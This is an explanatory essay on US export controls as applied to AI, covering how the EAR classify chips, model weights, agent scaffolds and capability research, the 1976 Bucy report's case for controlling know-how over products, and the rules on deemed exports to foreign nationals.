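# Export Controls on AI: Finished Models and the Know-How to Build Them

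## Goods, software and technology in export law

Export controls are laws that require companies, universities and private persons to get a government's permission before sending certain things abroad. They cover physical goods, such as machine tools and computer chips, as well as software and information. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers most of these controls. BIS first aimed its controls at artificial intelligence in October 2022, when it restricted advanced computing chips and the machines that make them, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Commerce Department went much further on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, according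 to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

It is unclear how export law should classify a trained model. A model might be a finished product, or artifact, like a chip, or it might be closer to know-how, the knowledge of how to design or make an artifact. The law treats the two differently and does not control most published know-how, so the rules for a model depend heavily on a few definitions that regulators wrote with machine tools and aircraft in mind.

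### Licences and the agencies behind them

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Officials consider the item, the destination and the recipient, and they can attach conditions. Most exports need no licence, so an exporter usually needs to check whether the item is on a list of controlled items.

The United States keeps two such lists. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, defence services and related technical data. BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. People informally call these items "dual-use", but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, the EAR also cover purely commercial goods and some munitions. For example, a fully automatic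 rifle is on the State Department's list, while a bolt-action hunting rifle is on the BIS list, available online as eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*. The two systems share much of their vocabulary, partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) rewrote "technology", "required", "published" and other EAR terms to bring them closer to the ITAR. The controls on AI chips and models are in the EAR.

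If only one country controls an item, buyers may simply get it from a seller elsewhere. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their restrictions through a body called CoCom, whose 17 members disbanded it in March 1994. Its successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among exporting states. Members agree on common lists of dual-use goods and munitions at plenary meetings, and each government then amends its own law. Wassenaar does not grant or refuse licences. The process is slow, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took more than a year to add the decisions of the 2019 plenary to the US control list (Federal Register, 2021). Governments that want to move faster have adopted matching controls without waiting for a Wassenaar decision. In September 2024, BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added semiconductor, quantum and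 3D-printing items to the US list to match controls that partner countries had already adopted.

### How the control list works

The Bureau of Industry and Security divides its export control list into ten categories by subject, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9), and each category into the same five product groups, lettered A to E in its *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*. Category 3, electronics, has examples of all five.

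| Letter | Product group | Example from the electronics category |
|---|---|---|
| A | Equipment, assemblies and components | 3A090: advanced AI chips |
| B | Test, inspection and production equipment | 3B993: certain lithography and wafer-inspection machines |
| C | Materials | 3C002: light-sensitive coatings for printing circuits |
| D | Software | 3D006: design software for chips with a recent transistor structure |
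| E | Technology | 3E001: information for developing or producing many of the items in groups A, B and C |

Every entry on the US Commerce Control List has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. The remaining digits are an unreliable guide to the reason for the control. The number 090 falls in the range for national security, but the reasons listed in the entry are regional stability and anti-terrorism.

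To find out whether a shipment needs a licence, an exporter looks up the item's entry on the control list and checks the reasons for control against a chart of countries. BIS gives the hypothetical example of a $10,000 item bound for Chad and controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The chart has an X for Chad under national security but not under anti-terrorism, and one X is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments only covers this item up to $5,000, so the exporter has to find another exception or apply for a licence.

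An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry on the control list falls into a residual class called EAR99, and can usually be exported without a licence. However, BIS can require a licence because of who will use an item or for what purpose, whatever its classification. Lawyers call this an end-use control, and the order to Anthropic rests partly on one.

Entry 3E001, in the last row of the table, covers the information for developing or producing artifacts elsewhere on the list, rather than describing a body of knowledge. Much of group E works this way, so know-how is controlled because of what somebody can build with it.

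### What counts as technology

A chip is a *commodity* under the EAR, even though people ordinarily call it technology. A commodity is any article, material or supply other than software and technology. *Software* is a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that can be converted into executable form.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines *technology* as the information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for certain narrower activities such as its installation or repair. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a conversation or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. Revealing it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The definition's examples include "models", but Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that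 the word has been there since at least 1996, well before anyone could have meant an AI model by it.

Three terms inside that definition have meanings of their own.

- *Development* covers every stage before serial production: design research, design concepts, prototypes, pilot production, layouts.
- *Production* covers the manufacturing stages, including assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance.
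- *Use* means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

Because the definition of "use" joins its six activities with "and", information counts as "use" technology only if it serves all six. A manual that explains how to switch on a machine and keep it clean, but not how to overhaul it, does not qualify. BIS can still control technology for one activity alone, but the entry has to name that activity.

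The strictest limit on technology controls is the word *required*. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Technology and Software Notes*, the controls apply to technology "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item, which means only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". BIS gives the example of an invented product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Production methods A, B and C together allow a manufacturer to reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings the product to 400 MHz. Only D and E are required technology. A, B and C are not controlled, even though the faster product depends on them, because the slower product needs them too.

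Information that meets this test stays controlled even when it is used for a less capable product. A firm that wants method D to make a 300 MHz part still has to apply for a licence.

How much technology the "required" test excludes depends on how the control entry describes the item. If the entry sets a numerical threshold, such as 400 MHz, the test excludes much ordinary engineering. Some entries have no number. The one for certain military aircraft covers them based on their design for military use, and BIS treats any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" as required, however trivial. An entry for AI models based on a function, such as finding software vulnerabilities, would probably cover more know-how than one based on a measured threshold.

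The EAR apply two tests to information, one after the other. Information counts as technology only if it is "necessary" for some item, and the list controls that technology only if it is "required" for a listed item. The statute behind the EAR also defines technology as information "necessary" for an item, but Mayer Brown's briefing describes the EAR as using "required" instead, which overlooks the first test.

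Under the same notes, an exporter who may lawfully ship a product can generally send the minimum information needed to install, operate, check and repair it without a further licence. This permission excludes development and production technology.

### One chip, four classifications

An AI chip for data centres is a commodity, and entry 3A090 covers it if it is fast enough. The upper tier of the entry covers chips with a "total processing performance" (a measure of computing speed) of 4,800 or more, and also chips that score at least 1,600 if their "performance density" (speed relative to the chip's area) is 5.92 or higher. A lower tier covers somewhat weaker chips. Both tiers exclude chips that score under 4,800 and that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A chip can normally be classified from its data sheet, without asking what its designers knew.

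"The software for the chip" could mean the programs used to design and make it or the programs used to run it. 3D001 covers programs specially designed for developing or producing the chip. Some design tools also fall under 3D006, which covers software for turning a circuit description into a factory-ready layout, or for tuning power and timing, when the chip uses gate-all-around transistors. 3D006 has no speed threshold for the chip. A driver is used only to run the finished chip, so 3D001 does not cover it, and it would be controlled only if another entry covered it.

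Information for making the chip, such as the layouts, the process recipe or an engineer's spoken explanation of either, falls under 3E001 if it passes the "required" test. A technique that alone carries a design over the 3A090 threshold passes, but a cleaning step that every factory uses on both slow and fast chips does not. The test is presumably harder to apply in practice than in the 400 MHz example, because engineers rarely get a chip over a threshold with two separable techniques.

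As printed in August 2026, the list requires a licence to export the fastest chips, and the software for developing them, to any country. The information for making them needs a licence only for a narrower set of countries that includes China and Russia. On paper, an American firm needs permission to send the chip to Germany but not to explain to someone there how to build it. This mismatch probably dates from January 2025, when a BIS rule made the chip requirement worldwide. The Trump administration has since adopted a policy of not enforcing that rule, although the text remains in the eCFR.

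A textbook on chip design needs no licence, even though someone could use it to learn how chips work. This is mainly because it is published, so anyone can buy it and pass on what it contains. Published information generally falls outside the EAR altogether and does not even count as EAR99. The book's contents would probably not be listed anyway, because general principles of circuit design apply equally to slow and fast chips and so are not "required" for the controlled kind. An unpublished manuscript containing only those principles would be subject to the EAR but on no control list. If one chapter disclosed the technique that carries a design over the threshold, that chapter would fall under 3E001 until the book was published.

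### Where AI has to fit

BIS must assign a letter, from A to E, to anything it adds to the list. Even its temporary category for items that seem to warrant control but have no permanent entry yet is split into five versions, 0A521 to 0E521. Mayer Brown suggests that AI models could go in this category. In AI, the choice of letter arises for model weights, agent scaffolds and capability research.

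*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. A developer first designs the model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and writes it as code. The program produces mostly nonsense until it is trained. In training, an algorithm uses large quantities of data to adjust the weights, which set how heavily the result of each operation counts. A single fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regarded the weights as the valuable part because basic architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than a new set of weights is to train. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and enough computing power can run the model, which makes weights look like an artifact. BIS described AI models as software programs in its 2025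 rule, but the entry it created there for weights, 4E091, has the letter E, which stands for technology.

An *agent scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold sends the model a task and a description of the available tools, reads the reply, runs any command it contains, returns the result to the model and starts again. A scaffold consists of programs, so it counts as software under the definitions, but it is harder to say whether any entry covers it. Many entries in group D apply to software "specially designed" for some listed purpose, and the EAR generally exempt software developed for general purposes, with no particular product in mind. Many scaffolds fit that description, though one built to break into computer networks might not.

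*Capability research* is research into methods that make models more capable, such as a better training algorithm or a new way to produce training data. It can exist as a paper, as code, or only in an engineer's memory. It resembles "development", which includes design research and design concepts. But information counts as technology only in relation to some item, and the list controls it only where a listed item requires it. A training method that improves small, unlisted models as much as the largest ones resembles the ordinary production methods in the 400 MHz example, which the maker of the fast product also uses but which do not bring it up to the controlled speed. A method that worked only above a listed threshold could be controlled if the list had a threshold for models and BIS were enforcing it.

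## Why know-how was judged to matter more than products

In the mid-1970s American export officials handled more than 200 licence applications a day, about a tenth of them for Communist countries. A routine sale of instruments seemed to get as much scrutiny as a contract to build a factory and train its staff. A Pentagon task force of industrialists and officials concluded that these priorities were backwards. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is often called the Bucy report after the chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The task force held that if design and manufacturing know-how escapes, "all other areas of control become moot".

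### The Bucy report

The task force had four panels, covering airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and solid-state devices (transistors and chips). Most members were executives and engineers from those industries. Each panel surveyed its industry in the United States, Europe and East Asia, assessed what Communist countries could already do, and examined how technology had been reaching them.

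The most valuable knowledge differed by industry. For jet engines it was in design and development, and for semiconductors it was in manufacturing. The panels on airframes and instruments located it in the experience of whole organisations, or "corporate memory". But all four panels agreed that the detailed knowledge of how to do things mattered most, which engineers learn slowly and rarely give away by accident, but can teach.

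The panels then graded 17 channels through which technology moves abroad.

| Rank | Channels, from most to least effective | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Turnkey factories (delivered ready to run); licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact; training in high-technology areas | High from every panel that gave a grade |
| 6–12 | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how; documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits | Mixed |
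| 13–17 | Licences without know-how; product sales without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits | Low from all four panels |

Licences appear three times in the ranking because the legal form of a deal is a poor guide to how much the buyer learns. A bare patent licence gives a company the right to make a product, but the company may not know how to make it. The Defense Science Board conceded that the ranking was "obviously arbitrary", though it thought the panels' close agreement was significant. The grades are expert opinion, and nobody had measured what any particular buyer learned.

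### Four premises

Bucy's conclusion depends on four claims: a product gives its buyer a limited benefit, know-how gives a lasting one, know-how moves mainly through active teaching, and governments can police that teaching.

The panels reported that taking a product apart rarely reveals how its maker currently designs and manufactures it, so the buyer gets little more than the use of the product. Officials could therefore judge a sale by what the product enables its user to do, and pay less attention to the buyer's promises about how it will be used. The task force made exceptions for products of direct military significance and for "keystone" equipment, meaning a machine that completes a production line when all the other machines on the line are ordinary. It also admitted that having a large computer passes on some know-how, since the people who run it become trained programmers.

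Nobody can take know-how back once a team has it, and a team that has learned to make one generation of an engine has a head start on the next. The task force did not expect controls to hold such a team back forever, and measured success by lead time, meaning how long the United States stayed ahead. When both countries are improving the same process in small steps, the follower tends to catch up through its own work and leaks from the leading country, so controls can only delay it. When the United States has made a conceptual jump, few people understand the new method yet, and their employers know its value. In those cases, the task force wanted officials to withhold the key elements from everyone except certain allies.

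The claim about teaching came from the ranking of channels by effectiveness. In the most effective channels, the recipient asks for specific information, applies it, runs into new problems and comes back with more questions, often for several years. This works only if the recipient has a clear goal, competent people and a supporting industry. The task force believed the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all three.

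The evidence that governments could police teaching was much weaker. A factory contract is easier to notice than a suitcase of components, but the task force also worried that American consultants and foreign trainees might pass on controlled know-how without realising that the law applied to them. Americans could also set up firms abroad and sell know-how from there, and such violations were hard to discover. Companies' own secrecy had worked in only one of the four industries, jet engines, and a recent incident had cast doubt on that one too. In the other three, some firms had sold know-how their competitors regarded as proprietary, usually for cash or access to a state-controlled market.

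Allies were another difficulty. CoCom, the Western export control body, had included Japan and every NATO member except Iceland since the early 1950s. Its members kept a common list of strategic items to withhold from the Soviet bloc, China and a few other Communist states. But CoCom was an informal agreement, and each member applied it through its own law. According to the Defense Science Board, some members could control products but not data, where Bucy wanted the strongest controls. The task force proposed to shorten CoCom's list drastically, keep the most critical know-how inside the United States, and cut off any member that let strategic know-how reach a Communist country.

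Bucy also had a commercial stake in the argument. Fogleman and Viator (1990), in *The Critical Technologies Approach*, note that he had made much the same argument to Congress in 1974, before the task force existed, and that he regarded market share as the only adequate payment for know-how. A policy that restricted sales of know-how but freed sales of products would have suited Texas Instruments. Fogleman and Viator do not accuse him of bad faith, and his interest does not make the argument wrong. But the universities, which might have challenged it, never took their planned part in the work.

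### What documents can do without teachers

Sociologists of science have tested the claim about teaching more directly by studying how people try to build things from written instructions. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully written down and perhaps nobody can. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but hardly anyone could explain how, and parents teach children by letting them try.

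Harry Collins, a British sociologist, studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser in the early 1970s. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he reported that no laboratory succeeded from written descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built a working laser, though contact did not guarantee success. In a smaller example from Nature's *The trouble with replication*, Western scientists obtained results similar to another group's once they had learned its way of greasing a thread.

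Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi looked for the same pattern in nuclear weapons. They studied the history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, and the experience of countries that built bombs later. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. Physicists at first expected the design work to be easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos for that reason. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

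The most striking case cited is the Soviet atomic bomb programme. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Even with excellent physicists and Stalin's full backing, Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. The programme also had plenty of documents. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a physicist who joined the Soviet department handling atomic espionage after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American.

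As Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war, so the four years it took are weaker evidence than they first appear. Britain is in some ways a better example. Several British scientists had worked on the original bomb, yet copying it took Britain longer than the whole Manhattan Project and produced a significantly different design. Iraq later bought key equipment, but then needed time to learn to operate it.

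Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an apparent counterexample. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to produce a credible bomb design using only unclassified information. They succeeded, but they never had to build the bomb. MacKenzie accepts that students have drafted roughly feasible designs from open documents. The difficulty he and Spinardi describe is in turning a design into a working device. They also concede that earlier programmes show later builders roughly how hard the task is, that civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work supply some of the skills, and that there may be simpler routes to a crude bomb.

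Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She compared the large Soviet and American programmes with smaller efforts, including those of Iraq and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Materials and written protocols were seldom the main obstacle. Programmes depended more on skilled people, and on organisations that let them work together and pass on what they knew. This may be changing, since *Nature* also reports that British researchers suggest biology is moving in the opposite direction from nuclear weapons, where skills are eroding.

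These studies support Bucy's claim about teaching, at least for physical devices. A reader can learn from a document which approach works and so avoid years of dead ends, but still has to acquire the skill by practice. If so, export controls on people who teach should matter more than controls on documents. US law does not really make that distinction, because its definition of technology covers both spoken and written information. The task force did not make it consistently either, since it ranked engineering documents one place above consulting. Less of the know-how probably has to be learned by practice when the method is itself a computer program, because a program has to spell out every step.

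### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The Pentagon adopted Bucy's approach in August 1977, when Defense Secretary Harold Brown issued an interim policy statement. Congress followed with the Export Administration Act of 1979. It required the Defense Department to compile a Militarily Critical Technologies List, and the criteria repeat the Bucy report almost word for word, as Fogleman and Viator show:

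- arrays of design and manufacturing know-how;
- keystone manufacturing, inspection and test equipment;
- goods accompanied by sophisticated operation, application or maintenance know-how.

The list was meant to guide officials who reviewed licences and had no legal force of its own. Congress wanted the Commerce Department to merge it into the actual control list. *Integrating the Critical Technologies Approach into the Defense Export Control Process*, by Van Atta and colleagues, sets out five ways for the Pentagon to route applications so that technical experts could assess them within the Act's new time limits, assuming no extra staff.

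The list soon became very long. According to Fogleman and Viator, the classified version ran to more than 700 pages, with another 10,000 pages of supporting documentation, while the public version was 243 pages. Exporters therefore could not see much of the material that officials might base a refusal on. The list reportedly included cigar-making machines and mattress fillers.

The list grew partly because its compilers had little reason to leave anything out. Their task was to identify technology with military value, and one congressional analyst testified that it was difficult to find any technology that had none. In 1987 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the whole export control system. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* attributes the list's problems to a lack of priorities and of information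 about what the Soviets needed. The compilers also had not had to consider whether an entry was clear or enforceable, or whether the Soviets could buy the same thing elsewhere. The panel thought Bucy's criteria attractive in theory, but found that experts disagreed widely about what counted as "critical", "revolutionary" or "keystone". After long deliberation it gave up trying to devise better criteria, according to the National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*.

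Bucy and officials at Defense and Commerce had insisted that science should remain free, but nobody could say exactly when science became technology. The list came to cover technologies that were just emerging from basic theory, and agencies used it to stop some scientists from publishing or presenting their work. A panel under Dale Corson had examined this conflict in 1982.

The task force had also proposed that the government watch know-how closely and, in return, stop controlling most products. The government largely kept its product controls. The National Academies estimated that in 1985 American firms exported $62 billion of civilian manufactured goods under the two main kinds of licence, about 40 percent of all manufactured exports. Two-thirds of the individual applications in one sample concerned items of so little military importance that any CoCom country could ship them to China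 without consulting the others. A US customs officer stationed abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

The Militarily Critical Technologies List survived for decades after that without serving its original purpose. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Defense Technologies* that the Pentagon's lists rarely informed export decisions. Officials considered them "too broad, difficult to use, and out of date", as quoted in FreightWaves' *GAO*. The Pentagon doubled the list's budget to $4 million and revised every section, then cut funding to about $1.5 million in 2011 and stopped updating the list, according to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013). By then it had more than 500 datasheets, each on one type of technology. Licensing officials preferred to call experts they knew. Others did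 use the list, including the staff who protect weapons against tampering and those who track industrial espionage.

### What the controls cost and what they achieved

Consultants to the National Academies panel estimated that export controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and nearly 200,000 jobs in 1985. Lost sales to other Western countries accounted for $5.9 billion of this, and lost sales to the Soviet bloc for only $1.4 billion. The consultants compared the existing system with a hypothetical one in which every CoCom country had the same controls. Their figure therefore mostly measures what the United States lost by being stricter than its allies, and does little to measure the cost of a shared system. The United States controlled 27 categories of goods and technology that were not on CoCom's list. American firms waited an average of 54 days for a licence, while Japanese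 firms selling to non-Communist countries usually had an answer within two or three days.

The panel printed the estimate as a frame of reference and did not base its recommendations on it. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of U.S. Export Controls*, a 1987 article in a materials science journal, omits that caution and attributes the $9 billion to the panel itself. The panel had firmer evidence from a much smaller case, the export of analytic instruments. In April 1984 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for about half the categories of these instruments that had needed one, and eight months later it reimposed controls on many of them. Exports rose to roughly 7 percent above what the consultants would otherwise have expected, then fell to 12 percent below it.

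Estimates of the benefits were even less reliable. A Pentagon study of 79 rejected applications to export to the Soviet bloc concluded that approving them would have saved the Soviets $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. The study assumed that the Soviets went without whatever was refused a licence. The National Academies doubted this assumption, but noted that most of the benefit seemed to come from a narrow range of technologies, which is roughly what Bucy would have predicted.

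According to Soviet records that French intelligence had obtained, about 70 percent of the Western items that the Soviets sought and acquired were under some form of export control. But the Soviets met only about a third of their requirements each year, and intelligence sources believed that they often paid at least double the market price. The panel inferred that controls made acquiring technology slower and more expensive but rarely stopped a determined buyer. Licensing also does not stop espionage, which the National Academies stress accounted for a large share of the most important acquisitions.

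This weakens Bucy's fourth premise, that governments can police the channels through which know-how moves. The panel did not want broader controls on unclassified technical data. It questioned whether the Soviets gained enough from such data to justify the controls, and it noted that some CoCom governments still had no legal power over intangible information. It also trusted companies to guard their own secrets, though Bucy's panels had found that they often failed to. If companies do protect know-how adequately, the government has much less reason to require a licence.

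### When to control the product

Since October 2022 BIS has controlled advanced AI chips primarily as products. This is largely consistent with Bucy's priorities, although it looks like a reversal of them. The task force wanted officials to judge a product by what it lets the user do, and a data-centre chip lets its owner train or run AI models as soon as it is installed. Taking the chip apart does not enable anyone to make another, because manufacturing requires specialised machines and long experience. Along with the chips, BIS restricted chipmaking machines, which Bucy would have called keystone equipment. Its 2022 rule also covered active teaching, by requiring licences for Americans who help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.

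Personal computers had many of the same properties in the 1980s, and controls on them failed. The National Academies called such goods "technological commodities" because factories in many countries made them in huge numbers and shops sold them to anyone. Advanced AI chips come from a handful of designers and even fewer factories, and a serious buyer needs thousands of them, so they are easier to control than personal computers were, though still not easy.

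The history suggests several features that help to decide where a control will do most good.

| Feature | Favours controlling the product | Favours controlling the know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the recipient | Available at once, through use | Grows as the recipient designs successors |
| Copying | A sample does not show how to make more | A trained team can make as many as it likes |
| How it travels | A few makers ship units that officials can count | Identifiable people teach over months or years |
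| Alternative sources | Few countries make it | Few people have mastered it |
| Recipient's position | Cannot soon make its own | Has the engineers and industry to absorb teaching |

Many items have features from both columns. Keystone machines almost always do, because they are useful on arrival and also help their owner build an industry. For some items, neither kind of control works well. A government gains little by restricting a product that dozens of foreign firms sell, or a method that outsiders keep rediscovering, as has happened with some AI training techniques.

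Bucy's comparison also assumes that selling a product gives the buyer a limited number of units. This is true of jet engines but not of software, because anyone who has the file can make unlimited copies without knowing how the program was written.

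## When telling a foreign national counts as an export

A *deemed export* is a transfer of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. US law treats it as an export to that person's own country. If an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled way of cooling turbine blades to a Chinese colleague in the same office, their employer may need a licence first. Bucy's task force thought know-how moved mainly through teaching, and this rule extends export controls to teaching within the United States.

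An employer needs a deemed export licence before giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States if it would need a licence to send that technology to the person's home country, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023). A firm that may email a design to Germany without a licence can therefore also show it to a German employee in Ohio. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

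### Release and the object code exclusion

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats any release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export, even if it happens inside the United States. The definition leaves out object code. A *release* occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person orally or in writing. Congress put the same idea into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations.

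Source code is the text a programmer writes, and someone who reads it can learn how the program works and change it. Object code is the version a computer runs, and people can hardly read it. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats source code as technology for deemed exports but excludes object code, presumably because running a program doesn't teach a person how to write one. This is roughly Bucy's distinction between a product and the know-how behind it. The exclusion applies even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that doing so is difficult and inefficient.

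The exclusion covers only transfers inside the United States, so sending the same object code to Shanghai is an ordinary export. The rule for controlled equipment is similar. A foreign student can operate a listed machine in an American laboratory, as long as nobody reveals controlled technology to them.

### Whose nationality counts

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder) or a "protected individual", a category that includes refugees and people granted asylum. *Harvard Law Review* describes foreign persons as people who are neither citizens nor "lawful residents", which is too loose because an engineer on a work visa lives in the country lawfully but is still a foreign person.

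Permanent residents are probably exempt because they have settled in the United States, so there is less reason to expect them to take abroad what they learn. The exemption also fits employment law. The category of protected individuals in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) comes from an immigration statute that bars employers from discriminating against the same groups over citizenship status. A researcher from Beijing who got a green card last month therefore needs no deemed export licence, while a Canadian who has worked in Seattle on visas for ten years might.

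For everyone else, the EAR count only the country where the person most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residency, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The ITAR are stricter and treat a release of technical data on weapons as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

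| Person working in the United States | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen on a work visa | India | India |
| Former Iranian citizen, now a Canadian citizen, on a work visa | Canada | Iran and Canada |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Germany, on a work visa | Germany | China and Germany |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None | None |

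Universities sometimes describe the ITAR rule differently. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* refers to country of birth, which the regulation does not mention, although most people have been citizens of the country where they were born.

The Commerce Department considered a country-of-birth test of its own. In March 2004, its Office of Inspector General (2004) warned that BIS's rules could let nationals of countries of concern obtain controlled technology. It recommended counting country of birth, so that someone born in Iran could not escape the restrictions by becoming Canadian. BIS asked for comments on the idea in 2005. Universities and companies objected strongly, and BIS withdrew it in May 2006.

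BIS set up a Deemed Export Advisory Committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin. In December 2007 the committee concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose and should be scrapped. It wanted a shorter list of controlled technologies, an easier process for trusted employers and a fuller assessment of each individual, covering birthplace, earlier countries of residence and conduct as well as citizenship. BIS instead kept the citizenship test and wrote it into the regulations in 2016. Some commenters complained at the time that it was unclear what counts as "permanent residency" in a foreign country. BIS agreed that the complaint had merit but postponed the issue.

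### Four cases

Suppose a Chinese engineer on a work visa joins an American jet-engine maker whose unpublished methods for cooling turbine blades need a licence for export to China.

On her first day she walks past a furnace that casts the blades, which is probably not a release. When BIS revised the definition in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily reveal the technology needed to make it. If she examined the furnace and its settings for an hour, that could be a release, because an expert can learn a lot by looking. Touch and sound also count as inspection.

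Later a colleague explains at a whiteboard how the firm shapes the cooling channels. This oral exchange is a release, even if no document changes hands, if it includes the part of the method that the control list covers. Explaining only general principles of heat transfer would not qualify. Neither of them has to think of the conversation as an export, because civil liability does not depend on intent.

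The IT department also gives her login rights to a folder of controlled drawings, which she never opens. BIS does not regard "theoretical or potential access" as a release, because such access reveals nothing. The State Department dropped its stricter view of theoretical access at about the same time, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*. But opening a drawing would be a release, and the firm would need access logs to show that she had not opened any. Anyone who hands over a password knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same permission as they would to hand over the drawings.

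Finally, she downloads the source code of a controlled design program. Reading it is a release, and because she caused the release with her own login, the requirement to get authorisation applies to her as well as to the firm. If she never opens the file, the answer is less clear, but copying it to her laptop is probably still a deemed export. The regulation covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that releases are only a subset of transfers. Downloading only the object code would not be a deemed export, but taking it to China on her laptop would be an export.

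### How a technology control plan works

Employers usually manage these situations with a *technology control plan*, written procedures that set out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

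The employer works out which of its information is controlled and for which countries, then checks the citizenship and immigration status of the staff who might see it. Most people will need no licence. For the rest, the employer applies to BIS and keeps them away from the material in the meantime, for example with locked rooms and restricted folders. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. BIS can approve the application on condition that the employer follows its plan for controlling access.

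The plan also has to cover informal contact, so staff need to know which subjects they cannot discuss with which colleagues. Somebody has to update the access lists when a person changes projects, gets a green card or leaves. The plan is easier to run when the controlled material is a set of drawings than when it is something the whole team talks about every day.

### Licences, audits and an exemption for chips

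The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to refuse few of these licences, though the figures are old. GAO reported in 2002 that the Commerce Department had approved 822 applications and rejected three in fiscal year 2001. Chinese nationals have long been the largest group, and Iranians, Indians and Russians have also been prominent. The newest deemed export statistics listed on an older BIS website cover 2018 to 2022.

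The rule may still be useful despite a low refusal rate, because employers may apply only for people they expect the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to approve, and officials can attach conditions instead of refusing. The low rate does suggest that the main burden is delay. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average processing time of 62 days for all kinds of licence in 2025, and calls this expeditious because the statutory benchmark is 90 days. The US-China Business Council (2026), a business group, calls the same figure a slowdown from 38 days in 2023. Neither figure separates deemed exports from shipments.

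Auditors have worried more about what happens after a licence is approved. In 2002 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department monitor whether employers were obeying the security conditions in their licences. In 2011 GAO found that the department still had no programme for this. In 2022 GAO reported that BIS had not fully assessed the risk of unauthorised transfers at universities. A senior BIS official later told the Commerce Department's inspector general that BIS had carried out all but one of the recommendations from the 2002 and 2022 reports, but the inspector general did not verify this.

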